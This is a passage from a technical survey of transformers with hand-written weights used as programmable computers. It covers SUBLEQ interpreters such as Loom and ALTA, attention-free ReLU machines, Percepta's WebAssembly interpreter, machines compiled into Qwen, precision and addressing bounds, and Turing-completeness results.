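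The adder in the 2023 construction also uses three thresholds and six ReLUs per bit. Turkcan applies the same kind of test to a difference instead of a sum, so he doesn't have to negate a number first.

The formula needs $D$ to be a whole number, so its input bits must be exactly −1 or +1. Attention copies are never exact, and Turkcan found that reading three operands at once produced larger errors than the single-instruction design. He therefore rounds the operands in the third layer, just before the subtraction. The eighth layer rounds the memory and the program counter, moving any value within 0.1 of −1 or +1 to exactly −1 or +1.

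### Writing through a pointer

A program often has to write to an address that it works out while running, such as element $i$ of an array. In the original SUBLEQ, a program can do this by changing an address inside one of its own instructions. In the restricted version, instructions are fixed, so a program has to test whether $i$ is 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a separate write for each case. For the 81 cells of a Sudoku grid, Turkcan gives a figure of about 400 instructions per write.

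Loom has a STORE instruction that writes to an address given by a pointer. Loom's write layer normally puts a result in whichever column matches address b in the scratchpad. For a STORE, the second layer overwrites b with the address the pointer gives, and the write layer then works as usual. With STORE, a write to the Sudoku grid takes four instructions, and the whole solver shrinks from 1,085 instructions to 284. The shorter program fits in a 146 by 512 table instead of a 164 by 2,048 one, which cuts the model file from 29 MB to 7.4 MB.

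Another instruction, FIND, searches memory by content and returns the position of the matching cell. If two cells match, attention averages their positions bit by bit, and the result usually isn't a valid position. Turkcan's compiler assumes the values in the array are unique but doesn't check.

### What the tests cover, and how fast it runs

Turkcan wrote a compiler for a subset of C that includes integers, fixed-size arrays, conditionals, loops and simple functions. He used it to build a sorting program, the Sudoku solver, a Snake game and a simple 3D shooter. A program needs recompiling if the table changes size, because its instructions contain column numbers.

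Loom passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests. Of these, 42 check single operations and 19 check instructions that write to two places or combine several writes. The other 50 are compiled C programs that run for up to 1,000 instructions. Rounding at the end of each pass keeps errors from building up over such runs. He also ran his programs on an ordinary software interpreter for the same instruction set and got identical results.

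The tests can't cover every state, however, and one detail in the paper looks wrong. Turkcan says the machine recognises a SUBLEQ instruction by checking a single bit of its first operand, the bit worth 32. That bit is on for columns 32 to 63 but off for columns 64 to 95, which also hold data in the default layout. As described, the machine would not recognise a SUBLEQ instruction whose first operand is in the second half of memory. Either the code makes a fuller check or none of the tests depends on this case.

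The default model has 4.7 million parameters, of which 99.9% are zero and the rest take only 27 different values. One instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on an RTX 4080, a consumer graphics card. A step of Snake needs about 84 instructions and a step of the shooter about 500, so at that speed they would take about 0.8 and 5 seconds. For interactive use, Turkcan offers faster alternatives, including the ordinary interpreter, which bypasses the transformer, and an engine that skips the zero weights. According to Turkcan's project page, one of the two demos based on the game Doom runs its enemies on the interpreter, and the other runs its game logic on the transformer.

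Turkcan also put Loom on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, where an instruction takes about 0.3 seconds. The only result he reports from the chip is that it correctly added 1 to 5. This shows that the design fits on the chip, but it is weak evidence that whole programs run there.

### ALTA: a compiler for looped transformers

Loom's weights implement one instruction set. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more general tool, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a looped transformer. The earlier compiler, Tracr, did not support loops. An ALTA program specifies the variables stored in each column, the attention heads that copy variables between columns, and a function that updates each column. The transformer block runs repeatedly until a chosen variable signals that the work is done.

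One compiled program determines whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Each column starts with one bit of the string, and only the first column starts out marked as done. On every pass, each column reads its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the column isn't, the column replaces its bit with the XOR of that bit and the neighbour's result, then marks itself as done. For the string 1, 0, 1, the columns end up holding 1, 1 and 0. The 0 in the last column means that the number of 1s is even.

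ALTA's compiler translates the update function into rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set this variable to that value". Each rule uses one hidden unit in the feed-forward step. A version of the parity program that uses relative positions needs seven rules. Tracr instead builds a table with an entry for every combination of values, and this table can become enormous. One ALTA program translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

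Shaw and colleagues also wrote a SUBLEQ interpreter in ALTA. Its block is a single layer, and each instruction takes three passes through it. The first pass reads the instruction's three addresses, the second subtracts and stores the result, and the third sets the program counter. The machine has no scratchpad. Every column keeps its own copy of the program counter and does the same subtraction, and the column at address b keeps the answer.

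This machine runs the original, unrestricted SUBLEQ. Each instruction is three ordinary memory cells, so a program can modify itself and write to computed addresses without a special instruction.

ALTA implements subtraction with rules about particular values, one for each case, which requires a wide network. Shaw and colleagues find that the number of hidden units grows as the cube of the number of values a cell can hold. With 8-bit cells that is $256^3$, or about 17 million, before any constant factor. In Giannou and colleagues' machine, the number of hidden units grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. Shaw and colleagues tested their interpreter on simple SUBLEQ programs, a less demanding test than Loom's.

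ALTA also lets researchers compare compiled solutions with trained ones. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on the parity task with strings of up to 20 symbols and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The compiled programs made no mistakes. A trained model with 40 weight-tied layers and relative positions had enough depth for the step-by-step method, but it got only 54% of the longer strings right, when guessing would give 50%. The trained models' mistakes resembled those of a different program, which counts the 1s, looks up whether that number is odd, and fails on counts that were not in its training data. A network therefore may not learn a compiled solution even when it is capable of running it.

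### A looped network without attention

All of these machines use attention for addressing, but a computer can be built without it. In *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers*, Liang, Sha and colleagues (2024) proved that a looped stack of 23 plain ReLU layers can execute SUBLEQ. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix, adds an offset and applies ReLU. The vector contains the machine's entire state, with its registers, program counter, data and program laid end to end.

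The network matches addresses by their dot products, as the looped transformer does. But the network's matrices connect directly to every bit of memory, so it doesn't need to search among columns.

The 23 layers are enough only for one-bit data. To read a $d$-bit number, the network repeats its two reading layers $d$ times. To add two such numbers, it repeats six layers $2d$ times, because carries have to pass from bit to bit. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes 96 layers in sequence, compared with one layer for Giannou and colleagues' adder.

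Liang and colleagues give a proof and no implementation. But *threshold computers*, a collection of hand-built machines on Hugging Face, includes a processor made only of weight matrices with a step function between them.

A programmable machine of fixed size therefore doesn't need attention. An ordinary processor is a circuit of logic gates, and a few ReLUs can act as a gate. Attention adds a way to use the same small matrices for any number of memory cells. In the 2023 construction, adding a column requires no new connections until the addresses need another bit. The ReLU network's width equals the total number of bits in the machine, and its number of weights grows slightly faster than the number of bits, even in compressed form.

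Liang and colleagues argue that their network is more efficient because a pass takes time proportional to $n \log n$, compared with $n^2$ for the looped transformer. But $n$ is the number of bits in their network and the number of columns in the transformer, and the comparison leaves out the repeated layers that longer numbers need. They also suggest that transformers' abilities may come more from simple parts like ReLU layers than from attention, but their proof can't establish this because it concerns weights that weren't learned through training.

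### Percepta's interpreter: a machine with a growing history

Loom and the other machines described so far overwrite a state of fixed size. A language model instead generates one token at a time and can't change the earlier ones. Tzamos and others at the AI company Percepta built a computer that works this way, described in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026). It executes WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and many other languages can be compiled to. The transformer has seven layers and a width of only 36.

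The prompt contains the program, and the model writes a record of the program's execution. To add 3 and 5, it writes a line that puts 3 on a stack, a line that puts 5 on the stack, and a line that replaces both with 8. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

Generating text token by token is also a loop, since the same weights run again for every token. But each pass adds only one token, and the machine's state is spread over everything the model has written so far. Reading a memory cell means finding the last token that wrote to it. To find the current depth of the stack, attention adds up all the changes recorded since the start.

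A history that keeps growing normally makes each step slower, because attention compares the new token with every earlier one. Tzamos avoids this by giving each attention head keys of only two numbers. The key for cell $j$ is $(2j, -j^2)$ and the query for cell $i$ is $(i, 1)$, which gives a score of

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

The score is highest when $j = i$. (A public copy of the post omits the key's minus sign, but then the highest address would always score highest.) Keys with two numbers are points in a plane, and the best match for a query is the point furthest in the query's direction. Software can find that point without checking all the others, in time that grows with the logarithm of the history's length. This works because the machine uses only the best match instead of the usual softmax mixture.

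Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, runs of millions of steps, and a solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. At five tokens per instruction, that speed is at least 6,000 instructions per second, about 60 times Loom's speed on a graphics card. The ratio is only a rough guide because the instructions and hardware differ, but it shows that a machine with a growing history can still run fast.

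The source of the weights is less clear. Tzamos writes that the model "learns" an interpreter, but also that he and his colleagues built compilation machinery to generate its weights. Percepta's GitHub page describes the code it released as a tool for compiling programs into transformer weights, so the weights were more likely compiled than trained. While this remains uncertain, the machine is poor evidence about training.

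Loom and Percepta's machine both have an interpreter in their weights and take the program as input, although Turkcan lists weights that don't depend on the program as something that sets Loom apart. The machines differ in their memory. Percepta's grows with every token, while Loom's is fixed, so every Loom instruction takes the same amount of computation but a program can run out of space.

### Compiling a machine into a pretrained model

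Giannou and colleagues didn't know how to combine hand-written weights with those of a pretrained model. In 2026 Divyansh Agrawal combined them in Qwenputer, where extra layers added to the open-weight language model Qwen3.5-4B act as a processor. The processor uses RISC-V, a standard instruction set that ordinary compilers support. A later version, QwenPU, can run a 260,000-parameter language model written as a C program. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) calculate in *LM²* that the large model has to process about 25,000 tokens for each character the small one writes.

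In LM², Chawla and Dhiman left out the processor and compiled a small story generator directly into 40 layers, which they placed in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each token now produces one character. But LM² can no longer be programmed through its input, because its weights contain one fixed generator, much as a network compiled by Tracr contains one fixed program.

Chawla and Dhiman had to design the generator around the limits of the host's arithmetic. Qwen uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but not 257. They therefore trained a network whose hidden neurons are either on or off, and restricted each neuron's connections so that its sum stays within a range of 511. Two ReLUs can then reproduce each neuron exactly, using the same kind of threshold test as Loom. In their checks, the compiled generator produced the same 300 characters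 as a separate whole-number version. The restrictions seem to make the generator less accurate at predicting text. It needs 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs (lower is better).

The extra layers widen the model from 1,024 to 5,632 and bring its file to 18.1 GB. They hardly affect ordinary conversation because the two parts barely interact. On 15 of 16 test prompts, the combined model wrote the same text as the original. Special tokens activate the generator, and on those tokens the compiled layers switch off Qwen's contribution. A separate program uses Qwen's answer to a yes-or-no question to decide whether a message is asking for a story. Compiled and learned weights can therefore share one model, but Qwen didn't learn to compute anything new, and the arrangement doesn't show how Qwen's own layers work.

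### Comparing the machines

In this table, $n$ is the number of columns, except for the ReLU network, where it is the total number of bits. $N$ is the number of bits in an integer, and $V$ is the number of values a memory cell can hold.

| Machine | Instructions | Layers per instruction | Width | Where the program lives | Does the state grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giannou and colleagues | SUBLEQ | 9 or 10 | $8\log_2 n + 3N + 1$, plus a buffer | Instruction columns | No |
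| Loom | 22, including SUBLEQ | 8 | 155 by default | Instruction columns | No |
| ALTA interpreter | SUBLEQ with self-modification | 3 | About $10V$, with hidden units growing as $V^3$ | Memory cells, mixed with data | No |
| Looped ReLU network | SUBLEQ | 23 for one-bit data, more for longer numbers | $n$ | Part of the state vector | No |
| Percepta | WebAssembly | 7 per token, up to 35 per instruction | 36 | Prompt | Yes, with every token |
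| LM² | None (one fixed story generator) | 40 per character | 5,632 | Weights | The generator's memory is fixed, but Qwen's attention cache grows |

The layer counts aren't directly comparable because the layers contain different amounts of computation. A layer of the ReLU network is one matrix multiplication. A layer in Loom has an attention step and a feed-forward step with two matrices, and ALTA's feed-forward step can have four. A design can also use fewer layers by making them wider, as ALTA does when it replaces arithmetic with a huge set of rules. That is one reason to be careful with records for the fewest layers, such as the four-layer SUBLEQ design that AI coding agents later wrote.

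Instructions also differ in how much they do. Adding one memory cell to another takes three SUBLEQ instructions, which is 27 or 30 layers on the 2023 machine and nine on ALTA's. Loom does it with a single ADD in eight layers, so it needs slightly less depth than ALTA for this task, although it uses more than twice as many layers per instruction.

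## Size, precision and running cost

A program on the 2023 machine uses layers, rows, columns and passes, and each depends on something different. In this table, $n$ is the number of columns and $N$ is the number of bits in an integer.

| Resource | Amount | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the block | 9 or 10 | Nothing |
| Rows (the width) | $8\log_2 n + 3N + 1$, plus a buffer | The logarithm of $n$, and the size of integers |
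| Columns | Scratchpad + memory + instructions | The length of the program and its data |
| Passes | One per instruction executed | The program's running time |

The machine also needs attention that is sharp enough to pick out one column, and numbers that are precise enough for its arithmetic.

### Layers, passes, rows and columns

Without the loop, the network would have to grow with the number of instructions executed. Giannou and colleagues say it would have to grow with the number of lines of code, but that number can be much smaller. The three-line program from the worked example takes three passes to reduce 5 by repeatedly subtracting 3. With 8-bit integers, it takes 67 passes to reduce 100 (34 subtractions and 33 jumps back), which on a ten-layer block is an effective depth of 670 layers.

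The width grows slowly with the number of columns. With 8-bit integers, it is $80 + 24 + 1 = 105$ rows for 1,024 columns and 185 rows for about a million. Loom uses 155 rows in the first case, including 42 for a buffer and 8 for its search instruction.

Loom's model file grows faster than its width. Going from 512 to 1,024 columns adds only nine rows but roughly doubles the file, to about 16 MB. This is probably because Turkcan gives each column its own constant offsets, whereas the 2023 equations copy one set across all columns.

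The number of columns strictly limits the combined size of the program and its data. Loom's default table needs 158,720 entries to hold 928 instructions and 64 bytes of data.

For $N$-bit integers, Lemma 4 covers values from $-2^{N-1}+1$ to $2^{N-1}-1$, or −127 to 127 for 8 bits. If an 8-bit program computes 100 − (−100), the result wraps around from 200 to −56, and the machine jumps as if the answer were negative. In Loom, a pointer is also an 8-bit number, so a program can reach at most 255 memory cells through pointers, however many columns the table has. Moving the 2023 machine to 32-bit integers would take 72 more rows, for a total of 177.

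FLEQ, the instruction that replaces subtraction with a choice of functions, needs a larger network. Giannou and colleagues prove that a machine with $M$ functions needs nine layers plus the depth of the deepest function, and a width of $O(Md + \log n)$, where $d$ is the largest matrix dimension. Every instruction passes through all the layers, even if it only adds two numbers. Matrix transposition takes four layers, which would explain why their machines for matrix inversion and gradient descent have 13 layers. For functions that the network can only approximate, the error falls with the square root of the number of attention heads, so halving the error takes four times as many heads.

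### How sharp attention has to be

The temperature $\lambda$ determines how much of the wrong columns gets into each copy.

Write $\ell = \log_2 n$ for the length of an address. Since each differing bit lowers a column's score by 2, a column that differs in $k$ bits gets $e^{-2k\lambda}$ times the weight of the right column. At most $\binom{\ell}{k}$ columns differ in exactly $k$ bits, so the combined weight of all the wrong columns, relative to the right one, is at most

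$$\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \binom{\ell}{k} e^{-2k\lambda} = \left(1 + e^{-2\lambda}\right)^{\ell} - 1 \approx \ell e^{-2\lambda}$$

A wrong column may hold −1 where the right one holds +1, so the error in a copied entry can be twice this. With 1,024 columns and Loom's $\lambda = 10$, the error is at most $2 \times 10 \times e^{-20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-8}$.

The published bound is far more cautious. Giannou and colleagues state that the error stays below $\varepsilon$ if

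$$\lambda \ge \ln\frac{n^3}{\varepsilon}$$

For 1,024 columns and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the paper's simpler error bound gives a $\lambda$ of about 25. The version in the appendix also includes the number of rows and the largest entry in the table, which raises $\lambda$ to about 30. At $\lambda = 10$, the simpler bound guarantees only that the error is below about 49,000, which is useless for a table of −1s, 0s and 1s.

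The derivation is loose in several places. It assumes that a wrong address lowers the score by only 1. It also treats every wrong column as if its address differed from the correct one in a single bit, although only ten of the 1,024 addresses do. Of the three factors of $n$ in the bound, one counts the wrong columns, another comes from replacing each wrong column's weight with the total for all of them, and the third is unnecessary.

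Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of techniques for writing transformer weights by hand, give a general bound that falls in between. If the best score beats every other by at least $\gamma$, the total difference between softmax and an exact choice is at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$. In the SUBLEQ machine, $\gamma = 2\lambda$. This table compares the values of $\lambda$ that guarantee an error of at most 0.01:

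| Bound | $n$ = 1,024 | $n$ = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Giannou and colleagues, $\ln(n^3/\varepsilon)$ | 25.4 | 46.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2n/\varepsilon)$ | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Counting columns by differing bits, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\log_2 n/\varepsilon)$ | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The first row limits the error summed over a whole column, while the other two limit the error in each entry, but this difference explains little of the gap. Loom's value of 10 is well above what it needs, and still would be with a million columns. Turkcan's version without softmax gave bit-identical results on every program he tested.

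A high $\lambda$ needs no special component, because multiplying the key and query matrices by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ has the same effect. A trained network could therefore learn sharp attention by learning larger weights.

### Removing errors after every pass

The last stage of a pass rounds each entry $b$ to −1, 0 or 1. The formula in the 2023 paper is

$$\begin{aligned} b_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\big[&\mathrm{ReLU}(b+1-\varepsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b+\varepsilon) \\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-\varepsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-1+\varepsilon)\big] - 1 \end{aligned}$$

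Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that the stage can remove, and it has to be below one half. The first pair of ReLUs moves the output from −1 to 0 as $b$ rises, and the second pair moves it from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor in front is $1/0.8 = 1.25$:

| Noisy $b$ | First pair | Second pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 0.06 | 0.96 − 0.16 = 0.8 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
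| 0.95 | 1.85 − 1.05 = 0.8 | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |

An error larger than $\varepsilon$ can survive. An entry of 0.7, for instance, becomes 0.75 instead of 1.

As long as every error stays within the tolerance, each pass starts from an exact table. Errors therefore don't accumulate across passes, and $\lambda$ doesn't have to grow with the length of the run.

Without this stage, errors would carry over. Giannou and colleagues analyse this case in their appendix, assuming that each operation adds a small error and passes earlier ones on without enlarging them. To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$ after $T$ operations, each operation can then add at most $\varepsilon/T$. This raises their bound on $\lambda$ by $\ln T$, or about 14 for a million operations. By the same reasoning, Loom's copying errors at $\lambda = 10$ would add up to one half after about 12 million passes.

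That assumption holds for copying but not for binary arithmetic. The adder multiplies the bits of an 8-bit number by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, then compares their sum with a threshold. If every bit of both operands is off by $\delta$, the sum can be off by $255\delta$. When the exact sum lies at a threshold, the resulting bit, written as ±1, can be off by $510\delta$. If that result went into another subtraction uncorrected, the error could grow again, so in the worst case a handful of instructions would be enough to corrupt a bit.

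With correction, the error has to stay small for only one pass. Subtraction in the 2023 design uses two additions, one to negate a number and one to combine the operands. Even if each multiplied an error of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ by 510, the result would be only about 0.01, which the last stage can remove. For 16-bit integers, the same worst-case calculation does not guarantee that the error will be small enough to remove at $\lambda = 10$. A designer could raise $\lambda$ or, as in Loom, round the operands before subtracting them.

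The number format also has to represent the adder's sums exactly. These sums go up to $2^{N+1} - 2$, and 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number only up to $2^{24}$, so the adder as written works in that format for integers of up to 23 bits. Larger integers would need a more precise format or an adder that works in stages.

### Narrower addresses need finer numbers

Addresses take up most of the machine's width. Each address has to distinguish $n$ columns, so it needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits, and the binary encoding uses one row per bit. Giannou and colleagues remark that using numbers with more bits could avoid this growth in width. Each number would then hold several bits of an address.

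Yang and colleagues compare several addressing schemes. "One-hot" addresses have a single 1 in a different row for each column. "Almost orthogonal" addresses are random vectors whose scores with one another are close to zero. The quadratic scheme, used in Percepta's interpreter, makes keys from $j$ and $j^2$. The layer-norm hash normalises a short vector containing $j$ to get an address. Another option is to space the columns evenly around a circle and use the sine and cosine of each angle.

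| Address scheme | Numbers per address | Smallest score gap for 1,024 columns |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,024 | 1 |
| Almost orthogonal | Grows as $\log n$ | 0.5 with typical settings |
| Binary, ±1 | 10 | 2 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1, but with numbers up to about a million |
| Circle | 2 | About $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | About $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |

Binary addresses have the largest gap here and need only ten numbers. Addresses whose length grows as $\log n$ can still be long if the constant factor is large. At this size, Yang and colleagues' formula for almost orthogonal addresses requires well over 1,000 numbers, more than one-hot addresses need.

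The circle and the layer-norm hash have constant width, but their gaps shrink as the number of columns grows. On a circle, neighbouring columns are $2\pi/n$ apart, and the gap is about half the square of that angle. With 1,024 columns, $\lambda$ must be about 320,000 to keep copying errors below 0.01, compared with 3.8 for binary addresses. Doubling the number of columns would quadruple $\lambda$. The quadratic scheme keeps its gap at 1, but it has to represent $j^2$ exactly, which 32-bit arithmetic can do for up to about 4,000 columns.

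### Graph algorithms at constant width

*Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) shows that a network of constant width still has a maximum problem size. Its looped transformers have hand-written weights and run standard algorithms on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. The number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

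| Algorithm | What it finds | Layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | Shortest paths | 17 | 3 |
| Breadth-first search | Nodes in order of distance | 17 | 3 |
| Depth-first search | Nodes by following each path to its end | 15 | 3 |
| Kosaraju's algorithm | Groups of nodes that can all reach one another | 22 | 4 |

They also describe a 19-layer network that can run any of the first three, depending on its input.

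Back de Luca and Fountoulakis supply the graph as a second input, an adjacency matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the length of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. Extra attention heads multiply their output by this matrix, so when attention selects node $i$, the product returns the lengths of all its edges. The graph is kept out of the main table because a list of connections for each node would take one number per node, and the width would no longer be constant. Giving each edge its own position would use up addresses quickly, since the number of edges can grow with the square of the number of nodes. With the separate matrix, the weights stay the same for every graph, but the matrix's $n^2$ entries still have to be stored.

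Three constants limit which graphs the networks can handle. Nodes have circular addresses, so a graph can have at most $2\pi/\hat\delta$ nodes, where $\hat\delta$ is the smallest rotation the hardware can represent.

A second constant, $\varepsilon$, is the tolerance of the test for whether one number is less than another:

$$[c < d] \approx \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

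This gives 0 or 1 unless $d$ exceeds $c$ by less than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, comparing path lengths of 5 and 5.004 gives 0.4. A smaller $\varepsilon$ fixes this case but makes the step steeper, and steeper steps were harder to learn in the paper's experiments.

The third constant, $\Omega$, is the largest value the network can handle when it chooses between two numbers. For nonnegative numbers, it selects $c_0$ when $\gamma = 0$ and $c_1$ when $\gamma = 1$ with

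$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c_0 - \gamma\Omega) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c_1 - (1-\gamma)\Omega)$$

Suppose $\Omega = 100$, $c_0 = 3$, $c_1 = 120$ and $\gamma = 0$. The answer should be 3, but the second term contributes 20, so the network returns 23. The two search algorithms number nodes as they find them, so $\Omega$ also limits how many nodes they can process. Kosaraju's algorithm runs depth-first search twice, and its limit is $\Omega/3$. If a graph exceeds these limits, the network may give a wrong answer or never stop.

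These proofs use attention that picks the best match exactly. In a footnote, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis acknowledge that with softmax, the temperature would have to depend on the size of the graph. So a network with fixed weights and fixed precision can't handle graphs of every size, even though its width never changes. The same applies to their 11-layer SUBLEQ machine, which also has constant width. (Precision affects what looped transformers can compute in theory, too.)

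### The cost of one instruction

In an ordinary transformer layer, attention compares every column with every other. Giannou and colleagues give its computational complexity as $O(n^2d)$, where $d$ is now the width. For 1,024 columns and 105 rows, mixing the columns takes about 110 million multiplications per head. One SUBLEQ instruction, which performs a single subtraction, uses four heads (one to fetch, two to read and one to write), so it takes about 440 million multiplications.

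Most of the attention computation is unnecessary because only the scratchpad has to attend to the whole table. The other columns need attention only during a write, when each has to attend only to the scratchpad and itself. Restricting attention to these cases reduces the computation to $O(nd)$, or roughly 100,000 multiplications per head.

Those figures cover only attention. The feed-forward steps also multiply every column by two matrices. If there are as many hidden units as rows, this takes about 23 million multiplications per layer, far more than the restricted attention needs. Software can avoid most of this work by skipping the zero weights, since only about 8,000 weights in Turkcan's machine are nonzero.

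The looped machine is an extremely inefficient way to run existing programs. An ordinary processor executes the same instruction with two reads, a subtraction, a write and a conditional jump. It goes straight to an address, so the number of steps doesn't depend on the size of memory. The looped machine has to check every column, so doubling the memory and program space doubles the computation per instruction in its more efficient form and quadruples it with full attention. Loom runs about 100 instructions per second on a graphics card, while an ordinary processor runs billions.

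### Where trained models differ

Most language models have a causal mask, so no column can read from a later one. With the scratchpad in column 0, writing to memory would still work, because the memory columns could read the result, but fetching instructions and data would not. Moving the scratchpad to the end would make fetching possible but prevent writing. Extra passes wouldn't help, because information could never move to an earlier column. A masked model can avoid the problem by adding new columns instead of overwriting old ones, as Percepta's interpreter does.

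Layer normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the −1s, 0s and 1s would no longer have fixed values. Yang and colleagues describe a partial workaround that stores the negative of every entry alongside it. The average is then always zero, and normalisation only rescales the column. The extra entries double the width, from 105 to 210 rows in the example.

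The rescaling can still break address matching. With 1,024 columns and 8-bit integers, a memory column has 18 nonzero entries (before doubling) and an instruction column has 40. If normalisation comes just before attention, as in most current models, it multiplies memory columns by about 2.4 and instruction columns by about 1.6. During a fetch, the correct instruction column would score about $10 \times 1.6 = 16$, up to a common factor. A memory column whose address is wrong by one bit would score about $8 \times 2.4 = 19$, so attention would select it instead. A designer could prevent this by adding filler rows so that every column has the same number of nonzero entries. Normalisation can also be useful in hand-written networks. Yang and colleagues show how it can amplify tiny differences to ±1 if every entry in the column first goes through a step that limits its size.

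Yang and colleagues point out that low precision can make softmax an exact choice if the weights of wrong columns are small enough to round to zero. At $\lambda = 10$, this would happen in float16, a 16-bit format whose smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, but not in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Qwen uses, which can represent much smaller numbers.

Bfloat16 causes errors in arithmetic, because the 8-bit adder needs sums of up to 510 and bfloat16 represents every integer exactly only up to 256. To test whether 510 is at least 128, the adder computes 383 − 382, which should give 1. Bfloat16 rounds 383 to 384, so the result is 2 and the top bit of the sum is wrong. Float16 is exact for integers up to 2,048 and would give the correct result. A network running in bfloat16 would have to keep its sums smaller, for example by adding a few bits at a time, which takes more layers.

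## What complexity theory proves about looped transformers

A looped transformer of fixed size has a finite number of states. In the eight-column SUBLEQ machine, once the program is loaded, the state consists of four 4-bit memory cells and a 3-bit program counter, which gives 19 bits, or 524,288 possible states. Each pass depends only on the current state, so the machine must return to an earlier state within 524,288 passes and then repeat the same cycle. Running the machine for that many passes therefore shows whether its program ever finishes. No algorithm can determine this for every Turing machine, because a Turing machine's memory has no limit.

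So no single looped transformer with a fixed number of columns and fixed precision is Turing-complete. As with the SUBLEQ machine, a claim of Turing-completeness has to be about a family of networks or a network whose memory grows, and anyone stating it as a theorem has to specify what stays fixed and what grows.

The size and weights of a network in the family may depend on the Turing machine it simulates, as Liu, Andoni and Hsu point out in *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026). In many proofs they also depend on the length of the input.

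A family of networks can have different weights for every input length, so a designer can store answers in the weights. For example, the network for inputs of length $n$ could store one bit that records whether the $n$th Turing machine halts, and the family would then solve a problem that no computer can solve. Theorists call a family uniform if one simple recipe generates all its members. The SUBLEQ machines of Giannou and colleagues are uniform, because the weights for a million columns follow the same pattern as the weights for eight, with longer addresses.

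### What has to grow

In 2021 Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved that a transformer of fixed depth and width can simulate a Turing machine by generating one token at a time. Their proof needs precision that grows without limit as the run gets longer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that about $\log t$ bits of precision are enough for a run of $t$ steps. Both proofs use attention that picks the best match exactly. In 2026 Hongjian Jiang and colleagues proved a version for softmax attention, but its precision grows in proportion to $t$ and its text grows exponentially.

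Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, instead let the network's depth and width grow as $\log t$, while its precision grows only as $\log \log t$. Like the SUBLEQ machine, their design restricts the table to −1, 0 and 1 and writes positions in binary. They calculate that rounding to bfloat16 would do no harm up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas the earlier designs can fail on short texts even with 32-bit numbers.

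Qian Li and Yuyi Wang (2025) kept the learned weights and the precision constant. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, describe the idea behind this line of work as treating the text as a queue. At every step, the machine reads the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. If the queue always holds $s$ symbols, the front is always the same number of tokens back, so attention only has to look at one fixed distance. The model needs a window of about $s$ tokens, however long it runs. But the distance depends on $s$ and is built into the position encoding, which marks how far apart two tokens are, so the encoding has to change when the memory grows.

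In this table, $t$ is the number of steps the Turing machine takes and $s$ is the number of memory cells it uses.

| Result | What stays fixed | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Depth and width | Precision, without limit; text, as $t$ |
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) | Depth and width | Precision, as $\log t$; text, as $t$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | Depth and width | Precision, as $t$; text, exponentially |
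| Brösamle and Eckstein | The design | Depth and width, as $\log t$; precision, as $\log\log t$; text, as $t$ |
| Li and Wang | Depth, width and precision | Window, as $s$; the distance in the position encoding |
| Giannou and colleagues | Depth | Number of columns; width, as its logarithm |

### Why one fixed model fails on long inputs

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that the finite-state argument still applies to a model with fixed weights and fixed precision, no matter how much text it writes to use as memory.

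Qiao and colleagues show that a fixed transformer must give the same answer to two of the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on, no matter how many intermediate steps it writes. The correct answers are all different, so it must get at least one of the sums wrong.

The proof begins with the position encoding. Most current models encode the distance between two tokens with the sines and cosines of angles, and rounded angles eventually return exactly to their starting values. If the model keeps two decimal places, $2\pi$ becomes 6.28, so an angle that advances by 1 per token repeats after 157 tokens, because $157 = 25 \times 6.28$. Attention cannot distinguish two identical tokens whose distances differ by 157.

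Now take a sum that already has a huge number of terms and add more, choosing how many so that the positions line up. Each extra token looks exactly like thousands of earlier ones. That leaves two cases for the softmax:

- The exponential of an extra token's score rounds to 0. The extra tokens then contribute nothing.
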